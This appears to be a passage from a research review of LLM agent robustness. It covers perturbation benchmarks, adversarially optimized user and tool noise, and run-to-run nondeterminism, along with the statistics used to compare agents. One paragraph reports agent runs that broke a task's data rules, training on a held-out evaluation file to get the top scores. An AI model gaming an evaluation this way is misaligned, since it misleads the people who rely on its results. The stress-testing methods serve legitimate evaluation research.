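Perturbations affected models with similar clean scores very differently. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best clean score on APEX-Agents, 88.0, and fell to 47.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell only from 84.0 to 80.3, although the two models are one point apart on a public index of general ability. V4-Pro chose the targets of the edits, however, which might have favored it. Across all ten models, more capable ones tended to lose less, but the association was weak and not statistically significant. Robustness on one benchmark barely predicted robustness on the other. The clean baseline of only 25 runs adds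 error to each model's measured loss, so some of these contrasts may be exaggerated.

The most harmful type of perturbation differed between benchmarks. For the five models with separate scores for each perturbation family, corrupted procedures did the most harm on APEX-Agents, though several other families were almost as harmful. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more harm than any other perturbation. The grading may contribute to this, because an agent that never asks questions fails these variants even if it handles everything else well. Either way, a company deciding which inputs to protect can't rely on a ranking from someone else's tasks.

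Xu and colleagues also conclude that an agent's weaknesses depend more on which input is corrupted than on how. They correlated the losses from pairs of families across models and tasks. The average correlation was 0.45 for families with the same target, 0.37 for families with the same type of corruption and 0.39 for families with neither in common. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the first two is 0.00 to 0.15. This is evidence of a slight tendency, and a weak basis for predicting how an agent will respond to a new edit.

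### What accuracy leaves out

An agent can recover from a perturbation and still waste a lot of computation. Xu and colleagues measured this for one model, Hunyuan-3-High, by counting tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. When the task was perturbed, its successful runs used 73% more tokens on average, and its successes per million tokens fell by 44%. The median successful run used about as many tokens as before, and a few runs that got stuck in loops accounted for nearly all of the increase.

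Such rare runs make averages hard to compare. Hunyuan-3-High passed only 16 of the 25 clean tasks on APEX-Agents. Suppose 2% of successful runs contain a long loop even without a perturbation. The 16 clean successes would then contain no loops with probability 0.98¹⁶ = 0.72, while the much larger set of perturbed successes would probably contain several. Perturbations may well cause loops, but the 73% figure could partly reflect the difference in sample size.

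For the same model, the subtlest change to the tools, rewriting a description, appeared to do the most harm. It lowered the success rate by 21.1 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for removing a tool and 4.3 for adding a fake one. One rewritten description falsely claimed that a file reader could open only certain types of file. Xu and colleagues reason that a false description is dangerous because the tool still works and returns no error that might alert the agent. The explanation is plausible, but these drops are net losses of only four runs out of 19, one out of 19 and one out of 23, respectively.

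The researchers also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a perturbed task after passing the clean version. The agent never remarked that anything might be wrong in 27 of them, and it didn't suspect in any of the 30 that someone had altered its inputs. The most common first mistake, in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and carry it into the answer. Because the researchers read only failures, these runs can't show how often the agent notices a problem and recovers. Only ten of the runs come from APEX-Agents, where the model's score fell by 41 points. Ten failures in 300 runs can account for at most 3.3 of those points, so most of the loss comes from runs the researchers didn't read.

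### Increasing the dose

Gupta varies how strong the perturbations are, much as a pharmacologist varies a dose. The perturbation level, ε, describes how heavily the test rewrites the request:

ε = sum of the weights wᵢ of the rewriting rules applied.

At ε = 0.1, the rules substitute synonyms, change date formats and reorder conditions. At ε = 0.2, they also paraphrase the request and add irrelevant remarks and mid-task corrections. A second scale, the fault intensity λ, describes how often tools fail. At λ = 0.2, 17.5% of tool calls go wrong. The faults include timeouts, rate-limit refusals, partial or outdated data, and renamed fields.

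The two scales combine with the number of runs, k, in what Gupta calls a reliability surface:

R(k, ε, λ) = average over tasks of the probability that all k runs succeed at levels ε and λ.

If an agent passes each run of a task independently with probability p, it passes all k runs with probability pᵏ. An agent with p = 0.9 passes twice in a row with probability 0.81. The surface therefore falls when p falls, and also when k increases under unchanged conditions.

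The experiment used Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are old models by now, on 20 tasks such as booking a meeting or ordering the cheapest product. There were two simple harnesses. ReAct alternates written reasoning with tool calls, and Reflexion adds a step in which the model reflects on its failures. With three values of ε, two values of λ and two runs per combination, each model made

20 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 480 runs.

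Another 320 runs compared different kinds of fault. The oracle checks only the final state, such as whether the right passenger has a confirmed reservation on the right flight.

Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% at ε = 0 to 88.1% at ε = 0.2, and GPT-4o's fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. Each rate covers 160 runs, half of them with tool faults, so Gemini went from 155 successes to 141. Both models declined by a similar amount, which makes a real effect more likely. But all the runs use the same 20 tasks, so much of the decline could come from a few tasks whose wording the rules happened to damage.

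The finer comparisons rest on very few runs. At ε = 0.2, ReAct succeeded in 72 of 80 runs and Reflexion in 69, which is little support for Gupta's conclusion that simpler harnesses are more robust. Agents succeeded in 79 of 80 runs when the only faults were timeouts, 75 when tools refused excess requests, and 77 with a mixture of faults. The two-run difference between the mixture and the refusals is weak evidence for Gupta's suggestion that variety may help agents adapt.

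### Noise chosen to cause failures

Wang and colleagues search for the noise that does the most damage. They derived five kinds of user noise and five kinds of tool noise from logs of real conversations between users and agents. User noise includes ambiguous requests, contradictory instructions, irrelevant detail, changes of topic and questions that probe the limits of the agent's knowledge. Tool noise includes failed calls, incomplete responses, false information, misleading signals and excess text.

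A language model produces the noise by rewriting a user message or a tool result before the agent reads it. Its output depends on a prompt, θ. The researchers revise this prompt again and again to find

θ* = the prompt that causes the largest loss for a reference agent, provided that the task remains solvable.

The reference agent uses a strong model such as OpenAI's o3. The researchers then freeze the prompt and use it for all 24 models, so every model faces the same noise generator. But the resulting losses don't estimate the effect of ordinary noise, because the search favors especially harmful examples of each kind.

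They injected this noise into three sets of tasks: customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, delivery and in-store service tasks from VitaBench, and search questions that require combining facts from several documents. Each model attempted each task four times. Accuracy fell by 20.8% on average, with declines of 21.2% on τ²-bench, 24.1% on VitaBench and 16.8% on the search questions. In four model families, noise in the middle of a run did more harm than noise near the beginning or end.

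Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are much more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise, but this seems to depend on the benchmark, as the most damaging target did for Xu and colleagues. On τ²-bench, GPT-5.2 fell from 0.81 to 0.61 with tool noise and to 0.72 with user noise. Averaged over all the tested models, scores there were about 15 points lower with tool noise than with user noise. On VitaBench, the average difference was less than 2 points, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.45 with either kind.

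They also report that models with extended reasoning are often less robust because they treat noise as meaningful and build elaborate arguments on it. Their main results give little support to this claim. Of the eight models tested both with and without reasoning, six lost a smaller share of their τ²-bench score with reasoning when tool noise was added.

Wang and colleagues' explanation of why failed tool calls were the most destructive kind of tool noise is hard to reconcile with the requirement that tasks stay solvable. They say that tool results are the agent's only evidence about the outside world, so it can't work out the true state by reasoning alone. If a failed call leaves the agent no other way to get that evidence, no agent could solve the task. If a retry or another tool would work, the task is solvable, and an agent that fails it gave up too soon. The average score doesn't distinguish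 between these cases.

The results for individual kinds of noise also need caution. On the airline tasks, the scores for user noise and tool noise are largely the same numbers in different columns. For example, 77.1, 66.7, 60.4 and 58.3 appear in both sets for Claude Sonnet 4. Two independent experiments are unlikely to produce such a match, so the airline results are weak evidence of which kind of noise is worse.

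### Where agents reach the ceiling

Rabanser and colleagues tested models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA, the general-assistant benchmark, and on airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. They ran every clean task five times, partly to measure consistency, and then perturbed the tasks with tool faults, changes to the environment and paraphrases of the request. For each perturbation, they calculated the capped ratio, R = min(P / C, 1).

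The environment changes alter the form of the data but not its content. An airline tool that normally returns "flight_number" and "14:00:00" might return "flightNumber" and "2:00 PM", wrapped in an extra layer of formatting. The test also renames the arguments that a tool accepts and translates them back before the tool runs, so an agent that reads the new names has all the information it needs. Most models had ratios near 1 on the airline tasks and high ratios on GAIA, both for these changes and for tool faults.

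The test injects tool faults with a probability of 0.2 per call, which sounds severe, but few of them may reach the agent. The written description has the agent retry a failed call. In the published pseudocode, however, the software around the tool makes up to three further attempts, which succeed with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so the agent sees a fault in only

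0.2 × 0.105 = 0.021,

or about 2% of calls. In a run with ten tool calls, the chance of at least one visible fault is 1 − 0.979¹⁰, or 19%. It would be 89% if every injected fault reached the agent. Even an agent that failed every run with a visible fault would keep a ratio of about 0.81. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, high scores for fault robustness reflect the software's persistence as much as the agent's. Gupta's fault injector gives error messages directly to the agent, which then has to decide whether to retry.

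Paraphrases separated the models much more clearly. GPT-4o wrote five versions of each request in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, typos and missing punctuation. On the airline tasks, most of the leading models lost little accuracy, but on GAIA several models lost a lot. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline tasks allow only a few valid sequences of actions, so an agent that slightly misreads a request usually still ends up taking the right actions. On GAIA, a small misreading can start a different web search.

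Some of the paraphrases may also have changed the task. In one example, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One paraphrase names Paris, which removes part of the task, and asks for "recent" census data instead of the most recent available. An automatic filter removed leftover formatting and very short versions but didn't check the meaning. All models received the same paraphrases, so unequal test material doesn't explain the differences between models. Those differences might still partly reflect how models interpret a vaguer request, which is a different skill from recognizing a reworded one.

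### Why large losses and ceilings can both be right

An agent could handle every renamed spreadsheet column and still never ask for a missing exchange rate. If someone renames the "Amount" column in every expense spreadsheet to "amountUSD", the agent can read the new name, understand it and carry on. But if someone removes the exchange rate for an employee's foreign receipts, the agent has to realize that it needs a rate, discover that it doesn't have one, and ask. Rabanser and colleagues' environment changes resemble the renamed column, while a third of the families that Xu and colleagues use resemble the missing rate.

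The suites' results are closer together where they make similar changes. Adding or removing a tool lowered Hunyuan-3-High's score by only about 5 points in the test by Xu and colleagues, and Gupta's agents nearly always recovered from timeouts. Both results fit the high ratios that Rabanser and colleagues found for mild faults and format changes. Failed calls had a much larger effect in the test by Wang and colleagues, cutting GPT-5.2's score on delivery tasks from 62.1 to 28.7. Those failures include tools that are unavailable or were never set up, so retrying the same call may not help. The term "tool faults" therefore covers both timeouts that a retry fixes and tools that never work, which an agent must handle very differently.

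The effect of a perturbation also depends on the task. Gupta's scheduling tasks took an average of 2.1 tool calls, so an agent had few chances to go wrong. Toolathlon workflows can run for up to 200 turns, and an early misunderstanding may affect everything that follows. Paraphrases had very different effects on the airline tasks and GAIA, even though the models and rewriting method were the same, which also suggests that the task matters.

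The suites also score success differently. APEX-Agents gives partial credit for partly right answers, while the airline oracle gives credit only if the database ends up in exactly the right state. Alongside ordinary accuracy, Wang and colleagues define a stricter criterion that requires the result to be right and every step to be valid. An agent that follows a misleading signal, notices and still produces the right answer would pass Gupta's oracle but fail this criterion. The detour is harmless for someone who wants the correct expense total, but it matters more if the agent emailed the wrong person on the way.

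### Relative loss and the capped ratio on the same scores

Relative loss and the capped ratio carry the same information whenever the perturbed score is no higher than the clean one. In that case

R = 1 − L / 100.

Xu and colleagues found average relative losses of 21.8% and 26.4%, which would be 0.78 and 0.74 if expressed as ratios. Changing the measure would not make these averages upper limits. The results below show where the two measures differ and how both compare with a simple difference in points.

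| Result | Clean score | Perturbed score | Points lost | Relative loss | Capped ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues: DeepSeek-V4-Flash on APEX-Agents | 88.0 | 47.0 | 41.0 | 46.6% | 0.53 |
| Xu and colleagues: GLM-5.2 on Toolathlon | 16.0 | 7.1 | 8.9 | 55.6% | 0.44 |
| Gupta: Gemini 2.0 Flash with reworded requests | 96.9 | 88.1 | 8.8 | 9.0% | 0.91 |
| Wang and colleagues: o3 on delivery tasks with redundant user text | 39.0 | 56.0 | −17.0 | −43.6% | 1.00 |

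GLM-5.2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each lost about nine percentage points, but GLM-5.2's relative loss is six times as large because it had few successes to lose. Relative loss, the drop divided by the clean score, is reasonable for judging what share of an agent's successes survive the perturbation, but the difference in points is better for judging how many more tasks will fail. Gupta's "8.8% decline" is a difference in points, so it isn't directly comparable with the relative losses that Xu and colleagues report.

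The cap matters when the perturbed score is higher than the clean score. o3's relative loss of −43.6% is suspicious, because irrelevant text is unlikely to improve an agent's work that much. The clean score is the likely cause. In their tool-noise results, Wang and colleagues give o3 a clean score of 53.7 on the delivery tasks, not 39.0, and against that baseline the improvement almost disappears. A ratio capped at 1.00 would have hidden this anomaly by making o3 look perfectly robust.

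## Why do identical runs of an agent end differently?

Identical runs end differently because small variations arise at several points and affect the agent's later steps. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) separates variation in how the model picks its words from variation in the servers that run it and in the tools and data it works with. For example, any of these can change which spreadsheet an agent opens first in an expense folder, and sometimes the total it reports.

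### Random choice of words

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score zᵢ for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / (sum of exp(zⱼ / T) over all tokens j).

A high temperature T evens out the token probabilities, and a low one concentrates them on the top-scoring token. In an example from Hydari and Iqbal, four tokens have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The first token's probability is 0.869 at T = 0.5, 0.637 at T = 1 and 0.453 at T = 2.

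The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. At T = 1, two runs draw the same token with probability 0.637² + 0.202² + 0.142² + 0.019² = 0.47, so they draw different tokens at this step more than half the time. Most steps have a more obvious next token, but a long run has many thousands of steps, so two runs are likely to differ at some point.

The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which repeats the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Researchers who control the model, the software and the hardware can therefore reproduce a sampled run exactly by reusing the seed. Some commercial services accept a seed and try to reproduce the output, but they don't guarantee it because the systems behind them can change.

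### Why temperature 0 doesn't make runs identical

At temperature 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. Runs can still differ because the scores vary slightly. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.

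The order of addition changes mainly with how busy the server is. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how its low-level routines divide long sums among processor cores. When the Thinking Machines researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, every result was identical to the last bit, but the result for a single row changed when they multiplied it alone instead of with 2,047 others. The arithmetic is therefore repeatable for a given batch size, but a user can't control who else is using the server. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how such small differences accumulate through the model's layers until they change a token. A tiny difference is enough to change the token when two candidates are almost tied for the top score.

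The number format matters too. BF16, a common format, keeps fewer significant digits than FP16, though both use 16 bits. In tests of four small models on mathematics and coding problems, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the probability of the top token fluctuated roughly 4.5 to 11 times as much with BF16 as with FP16.

Engineers can remove the effect of batch size by writing routines that always add numbers in the same order. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), developers of model-serving software have begun to adopt these routines. They run somewhat slower, and a researcher who uses a hosted model usually can't tell whether the provider has switched them on.

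### Tools, clocks and networks

Even a perfectly repeatable model can act differently if its tools return different results. A currency website may quote a new exchange rate between two runs, or a file search may time out because the machine is busy. Restoring the expense folder between runs resets the files but not the exchange rate or the machine's workload.

*EnvPilot* (2026) shows how much a temperature-0 agent can vary when it works with real tools. The agent installs software projects and gets them running. In three trials on the same 112 projects, it succeeded with 78, 84 and 87, a range of 8 percentage points. The researchers name network delays, varying responses from online services and small fluctuations in the model's output as possible causes, but we can't separate their effects using only three totals.

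The ten simulated tools in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) always return the same output for the same input, so every difference between runs has to start with the model. *ContractBench* (2026) goes further by using a virtual clock, fixed seeds and temperature 0. Most combinations of model and task gave identical results in all three runs, and 25 of the 33 tasks hardly varied. Most of the variation came from eight tasks with tight time limits or limits on requests. Because this environment responds identically to identical actions, the differences probably began with numerical variation in the model, and the tight limits turned small changes of strategy into failures.

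### How an early difference spreads

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of an agent that was asked to add a method to Django, a widely used web framework. The agent used the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0. The model's reasoning was identical in both runs for 93 tokens, then continued "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and found the right part of the code, but inserted the method at the wrong point and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, examined the code more carefully and solved the task.

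Once one token differs, the model computes every later token from different text. A different tool call then returns a different result, which becomes part of the input for the next decision. In the runs that Bjarnason and colleagues compared, the first difference typically came within the first 1% of the run. For the model DeepSWE-preview in one harness, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0, in runs thousands of tokens long.

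An early difference in wording may not have caused a later failure. Such differences are often harmless, and the two Django runs had many later chances to diverge. To find out whether "search" was worse than "check", a researcher would have to restart the agent many times from each version and compare the success rates.

There is some evidence that results vary more on longer tasks. *ARIA* (2026) ran six scenarios five times each with an agent that tested a car's touchscreen system. Each scenario that took one to three navigation steps ended the same way in all five runs. A scenario that took the agent through deep menus ended in a pass on some runs and in a bug report or an error on others. With only six scenarios, though, length is hard to separate from difficulty.

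### Sixty thousand runs

Bjarnason and colleagues measured run noise on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent fixes a reported problem in a real software project and automated tests check the fix. They used three models in two harnesses, each at its recommended temperature and at temperature 0, and ran the whole benchmark ten times per configuration:

3 × 2 × 2 × 10 × 500 = 60,000 runs.

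The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved and the standard deviation across the ten runs.

| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
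| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The gap between a configuration's best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time. So if a new agent beats an old one by 2 points when each is run once, it may be no better. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs such a comparison needs.

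Temperature 0 did not reduce the standard deviation in any of the six pairs. The standard deviation was higher in four, but an estimate from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, so this is weak evidence that temperature 0 adds noise. One model, DeepSWE-preview, also did worse at temperature 0, with a solve rate 11 points lower in one harness and 15 points lower in the other. A researcher who sets the temperature to 0 to make runs repeatable may therefore test a worse agent and still get results that vary between runs.

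### At least one success, or all successes

Repeated runs allow two further measures. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, which matters when someone can check the results and keep a good one. pass^k is the probability that all k succeed, which matters when an agent does the same job every month and nobody checks. If an agent makes m runs of a task and c of them succeed, the estimates are

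pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The formulas consider every possible group of k runs and count the groups with at least one success, or with nothing but successes.

Suppose an agent totals the expense folder correctly in 6 of 10 runs. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to choose three runs. Four of these groups contain only failures, and 20 contain only successes, so

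pass@3 = 1 − 4/120 = 0.967

pass^3 = 20/120 = 0.167.

The same agent looks almost certain to succeed by one measure and unreliable by the other. The estimate of pass@5 is exactly 1 because only four runs failed, so any group of five must include a success. An agent with a true success probability of 0.6 would still fail five times in a row about 1% of the time, so estimates with k close to m need some caution. With one run per task, only k = 1 is possible, and both measures equal the ordinary pass rate.

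Researchers average these estimates over all the tasks in a benchmark. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, at its recommended temperature, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If the agent had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. The real figures are much closer together because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and hardly ever solves others. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

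These figures also show how much of the variance is run noise. The difference between pass@5 and pass^5 is the share of tasks on which five runs would disagree, which is 37.4% for DeepSWE-preview and 27.1% for Devstral-2. For a task with success probability p and q = p(1 − p), the chance that five runs disagree is

1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵ = 5q(1 − q).

Since q is never more than 0.25, this chance is between 3.75q and 5q. The average q for DeepSWE-preview is therefore between 0.075 and 0.100, so run noise makes up 33% to 44% of the total variance of 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.226. For Devstral-2, it makes up 23% to 31%. Differences between tasks account for the rest.

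If the 500 tasks vary independently, an average q of 0.075 to 0.100 implies a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.4 points for DeepSWE-preview's overall score. The observed standard deviation was 1.5 points, which is close to that range, so there is little sign that tasks tended to succeed or fail together within a run.

### Where the noise gathers

In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) tested which tasks were unstable by running GLM-5.1 five times on each point of their benchmark. The benchmark pairs each of 16 programming scenarios with two simulated users, one neutral and one rude, for 32 scenario points. They chose GLM-5.1 because a mid-range model was likely to reveal instability. The model passed the formal checks all five times on 15 points, failed all five times on one, and had mixed results on the other 16.

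Half of the points were unstable, which is more than the "small set of unstable points" they describe. The true share may be larger, since an agent with a success probability of 0.8 passes five times out of five about a third of the time. Their overall quality index still varied little, with a mean of 67.28 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.94. The pass-or-fail checks are only one of six equally weighted parts of the index, and a language model grades the other five. The overall score can therefore stay stable even when task completion varies greatly between runs.

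The number of unstable tasks also depends on the model. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* reports three identical runs of a database benchmark with each of three models. Two of the models had 21 or 22 unstable tasks each, and the third had 7.

### The same task many times

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, ran agents 312 times on one task. The agent receives a working program that predicts which airline flights will leave late, and tries to improve it. The score, AUC, is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one, measured on a million flights that the agent never sees. The study paired each of three harnesses with each of two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times.

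Scores from repeated runs of the same model and harness typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, which is larger than the 0.0095 gap between the average scores of the best and worst pairings. In comparisons of two harnesses on the same model, each averaged over three runs, the weaker harness came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible draws. Retraining a finished prediction program changed its score by only about 0.0002, so most of this variation came from differences in what the agents wrote, and perhaps from changes at the company hosting the models.

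Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, for example by training on a file reserved for evaluation, and these ten included the seven highest scores. A single run would have had about a 3% chance of revealing such behavior. Every run that followed the rules beat the original program, so almost any single run would have shown that large effect. Keeping the best rule-abiding result of three attempts raised the median score by 0.0081, nearly as much as the gap between the best and worst pairings.

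Partial credit can make the swings on one task much larger. In *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents did office work in real business applications through a web browser. On a task about a staff grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.000, 0.214 and 0.679 in three runs. On an expense reimbursement task, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70. The researchers attribute these swings to path dependence. For example, an agent that spends fifty steps struggling with an unfamiliar form may have too few left for the rest of the task. They picked these cases to illustrate the problem, so the swings aren't typical. Across four models, the best of three runs scored about 8 points higher on average than a single run.

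They also rule out the environment as a cause because they reset the applications before every run. A reset restores the data but doesn't control how fast pages load, so timing may still have played a part. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 on the reimbursement task all three times, which they read as a sign of consistent failure. That may be right, but an agent that does much better in a third of its runs would still score low three times in a row about 30% of the time.

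In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) ran a more recent model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ten times on the same 20 games from ARC-AGI-3. The agent has to work out the rules of these unfamiliar games by playing, and its score depends on how many levels it completes and how few actions it needs compared with people. The model had written its own harness, which the researchers froze before the ten runs. The scores ranged from 43.38 to 55.37, with a mean of 48.53 and a standard deviation of 3.99.

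Individual games varied much more, with a median standard deviation of 18.78 points. Averaging 20 independent games with that spread would give a standard deviation of 18.78/√20 = 4.2, close to the observed 3.99. The researchers chose this harness after seeing its first score, 53.56, which was the second highest of the ten and 5 points above the average. A result chosen for closer study because it is striking is often a lucky one. Even so, all ten runs of the final version scored far above the first version's 20.38.

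### How far these figures carry over

A standard deviation of 1.5 points belongs to a benchmark of 500 tasks. For a test with N independent tasks, the standard deviation caused by run noise is

√(average of p(1 − p) / N).

Each clean baseline that Xu and colleagues used had 25 tasks. With the same instability per task, the spread between runs would be 1.5 × √(500/25) = 6.7 points. The spread will be different for harder tasks or for scores that give partial credit. It also depends on the test data, and it halved when Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored the same flight programs on data from a later year.

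Newer models will often be less noisy on older benchmarks because they pass nearly everything. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a 2026 comparison called HarnessTax, in which the strongest pairing solved 97.8% of its attempts on a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark. At that level, run noise on 500 tasks can't exceed 0.7 points. The three models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved between 16% and 64%, which leaves much more room for chance. But researchers move on to harder tasks as models improve, and the ARC-AGI-3 reruns show that a strong model can be very inconsistent on tasks it has only partly mastered.

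Some repeated runs agree closely. *MemCode* (2026) reports six temperature-0 runs of a system that answers questions about long conversations, using the older model GPT-4o mini. The totals differed by at most 13 questions out of 1,540, or 0.84 percentage points. If every question had independently had the average success probability of 0.78, the standard deviation of the totals would have been about 1.05 points, larger than the entire observed range, so most questions must have had nearly fixed outcomes. The system only retrieves stored information and writes an answer, so it has far fewer chances to go wrong than an agent doing a long task with tools.

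The 60,000 runs also leave out a common kind of harness. Both harnesses tested kept the full history of each run, whereas many agents in use summarize or drop earlier text when it grows too long. Bjarnason and colleagues leave to future work how this shortening affects the variation between identical runs.

A perturbation can also change how much an agent's results vary between runs. When Zhang and colleagues gave one service CSV files, it became far less consistent. Researchers who measure this variation only on the clean task may therefore greatly underestimate it for the perturbed copy.

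## What can one clean run and one perturbed run show?

If researchers run an agent once on the clean version and once on the perturbed version of many tasks, they can estimate how much the perturbation changes its average score. They can't tell which tasks the perturbation made harder. Suppose they have 100 folders like the expense folder and add an old draft to a copy of each one. The agent makes one attempt at every clean folder and one at every copy:

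| | Passes with the draft | Fails with the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Passes without the draft | 40 | 25 |
| Fails without the draft | 15 | 20 |

The agent passes 65 clean tasks and 55 perturbed ones, a loss of 10 percentage points.

### Estimating the average loss

For each task, let p be the agent's probability of passing the clean version and q its probability of passing the perturbed version. Let D be the clean result minus the perturbed result. D is 1 when the agent passes only the clean version, −1 when it passes only the perturbed version, and 0 when both runs end the same way.

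Over many repetitions, D would average p − q, the true loss on that task. A single value of D is therefore an unbiased but very noisy estimate of this loss, and the mean of D over all the tasks is an unbiased estimate of the average loss. Here, that mean is (25 − 15)/100 = 0.10.

The spread of D across tasks gives the margin of error. D² is 1 for the 40 tasks with different results and 0 for the rest, so

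variance of D = 0.40 − 0.10² = 0.39

standard error = √(0.39/100) = 0.062.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from about −2 to 22 points. The draft may do no harm, or it may make the agent fail an additional fifth of the tasks.

The researchers don't need to know how noisy the runs are, because the variance of D already includes the noise:

variance of D = (variance of p − q between tasks) + (average of p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) over tasks).

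The interval is valid for a population of tasks like these 100. For these 100 tasks alone, it is somewhat too wide, because it allows for the possibility that a different selection of tasks would have larger or smaller losses.

As with a single score, one run per condition gives only the total noise, without separating run noise from differences between questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that run noise is usually the larger part in comparisons between pairs of models. In its comparison of two training runs that started from the same model, the standard error due to differences between questions was only about a sixth of that due to run noise. Perturbation tests may well be similar, since they also compare two closely related conditions.

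Pairing each perturbed run with the clean run of the same task usually narrows the interval, because some tasks are hard in both conditions. If the researchers treated the two sets of results as unrelated, the interval would run from about −4 to 24 points. Pairing narrows it only slightly in this example because passing one version of a folder is a weak predictor of passing the other.

### Discordant pairs and McNemar's test

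The 40 tasks whose two runs end differently are the discordant pairs. If the draft has no effect on a task, the agent passes with the same probability p in both conditions. It then passes only the clean version with probability p(1 − p), and only the perturbed version with the same probability. Each discordant pair is therefore like a fair coin toss, however hard the task is.

McNemar's exact test, which Jarmak recommends for paired pass-or-fail results, uses this fact. It calculates how often fair coins would split at least as unevenly as the observed results. With b losses, c gains and d = b + c discordant pairs, the P-value is

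P = 2 × [C(d, 0) + C(d, 1) + … + C(d, m)] / 2ᵈ,

where m is the smaller of b and c, and the result can't exceed 1. For 25 losses and 15 gains, P is 0.15. Forty fair coins would split this unevenly about 15% of the time, so the results are only weak evidence that the draft does harm.

The same reasoning gives a quick way to judge a difference. If the perturbation has no effect, each discordant pair adds 1 or −1 to the net number of losses with equal probability. The net number then has a standard deviation of √d tasks, so the difference in scores has a standard deviation of

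√d / n.

With 40 discordant pairs among 100 tasks, this is 6.3 points. The observed loss of 10 points is 1.6 standard deviations from zero.

The exact test is especially useful when few results change. *Lost in the Request* (2026) tested email agents on differently worded requests. In the part of the study with one run per question, the median comparison had 18 discordant pairs, and 20 of the 114 comparisons had fewer than 10. A popular alternative, the bootstrap, repeatedly draws tasks at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference each time. It can understate the uncertainty when there are few discordant pairs.

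For example, suppose five of 100 tasks change and all five are losses. The exact test gives P = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. A bootstrap sample shows no loss only if it misses all five tasks, which happens with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.006. The bootstrap therefore gives a two-sided P-value of about 0.012, which makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. The smallest number of changed tasks that can give an exact P-value below 0.05 is six, all changing in the same direction.

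### A noise floor for web agents

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable*, measured how much a web agent's score changes when it repeats the same tasks. They were comparing six ways of showing a web page to an agent, such as text, a screenshot or both. For three of these, they reran the agent on the same 224 tasks on a classified ads site, using the model Qwen3-VL-235B.

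Between 12.1% and 14.3% of the tasks ended differently the second time, even at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. That is 27 to 32 discordant pairs, so the no-effect standard deviation is between

√27/224 = 2.3 points and √32/224 = 2.5 points.

The average success rate actually moved by 0.89 to 2.23 points, which is about what this calculation predicts.

Wei and colleagues conclude that a single rerun would be unlikely to produce a difference of roughly 3.8 to 4.2 points or more. Their threshold is 1.645 standard deviations, which random variation exceeds 5% of the time in one chosen direction. Allowing for differences in either direction raises the threshold to 1.96 standard deviations, or about 4.5 to 5.0 points.

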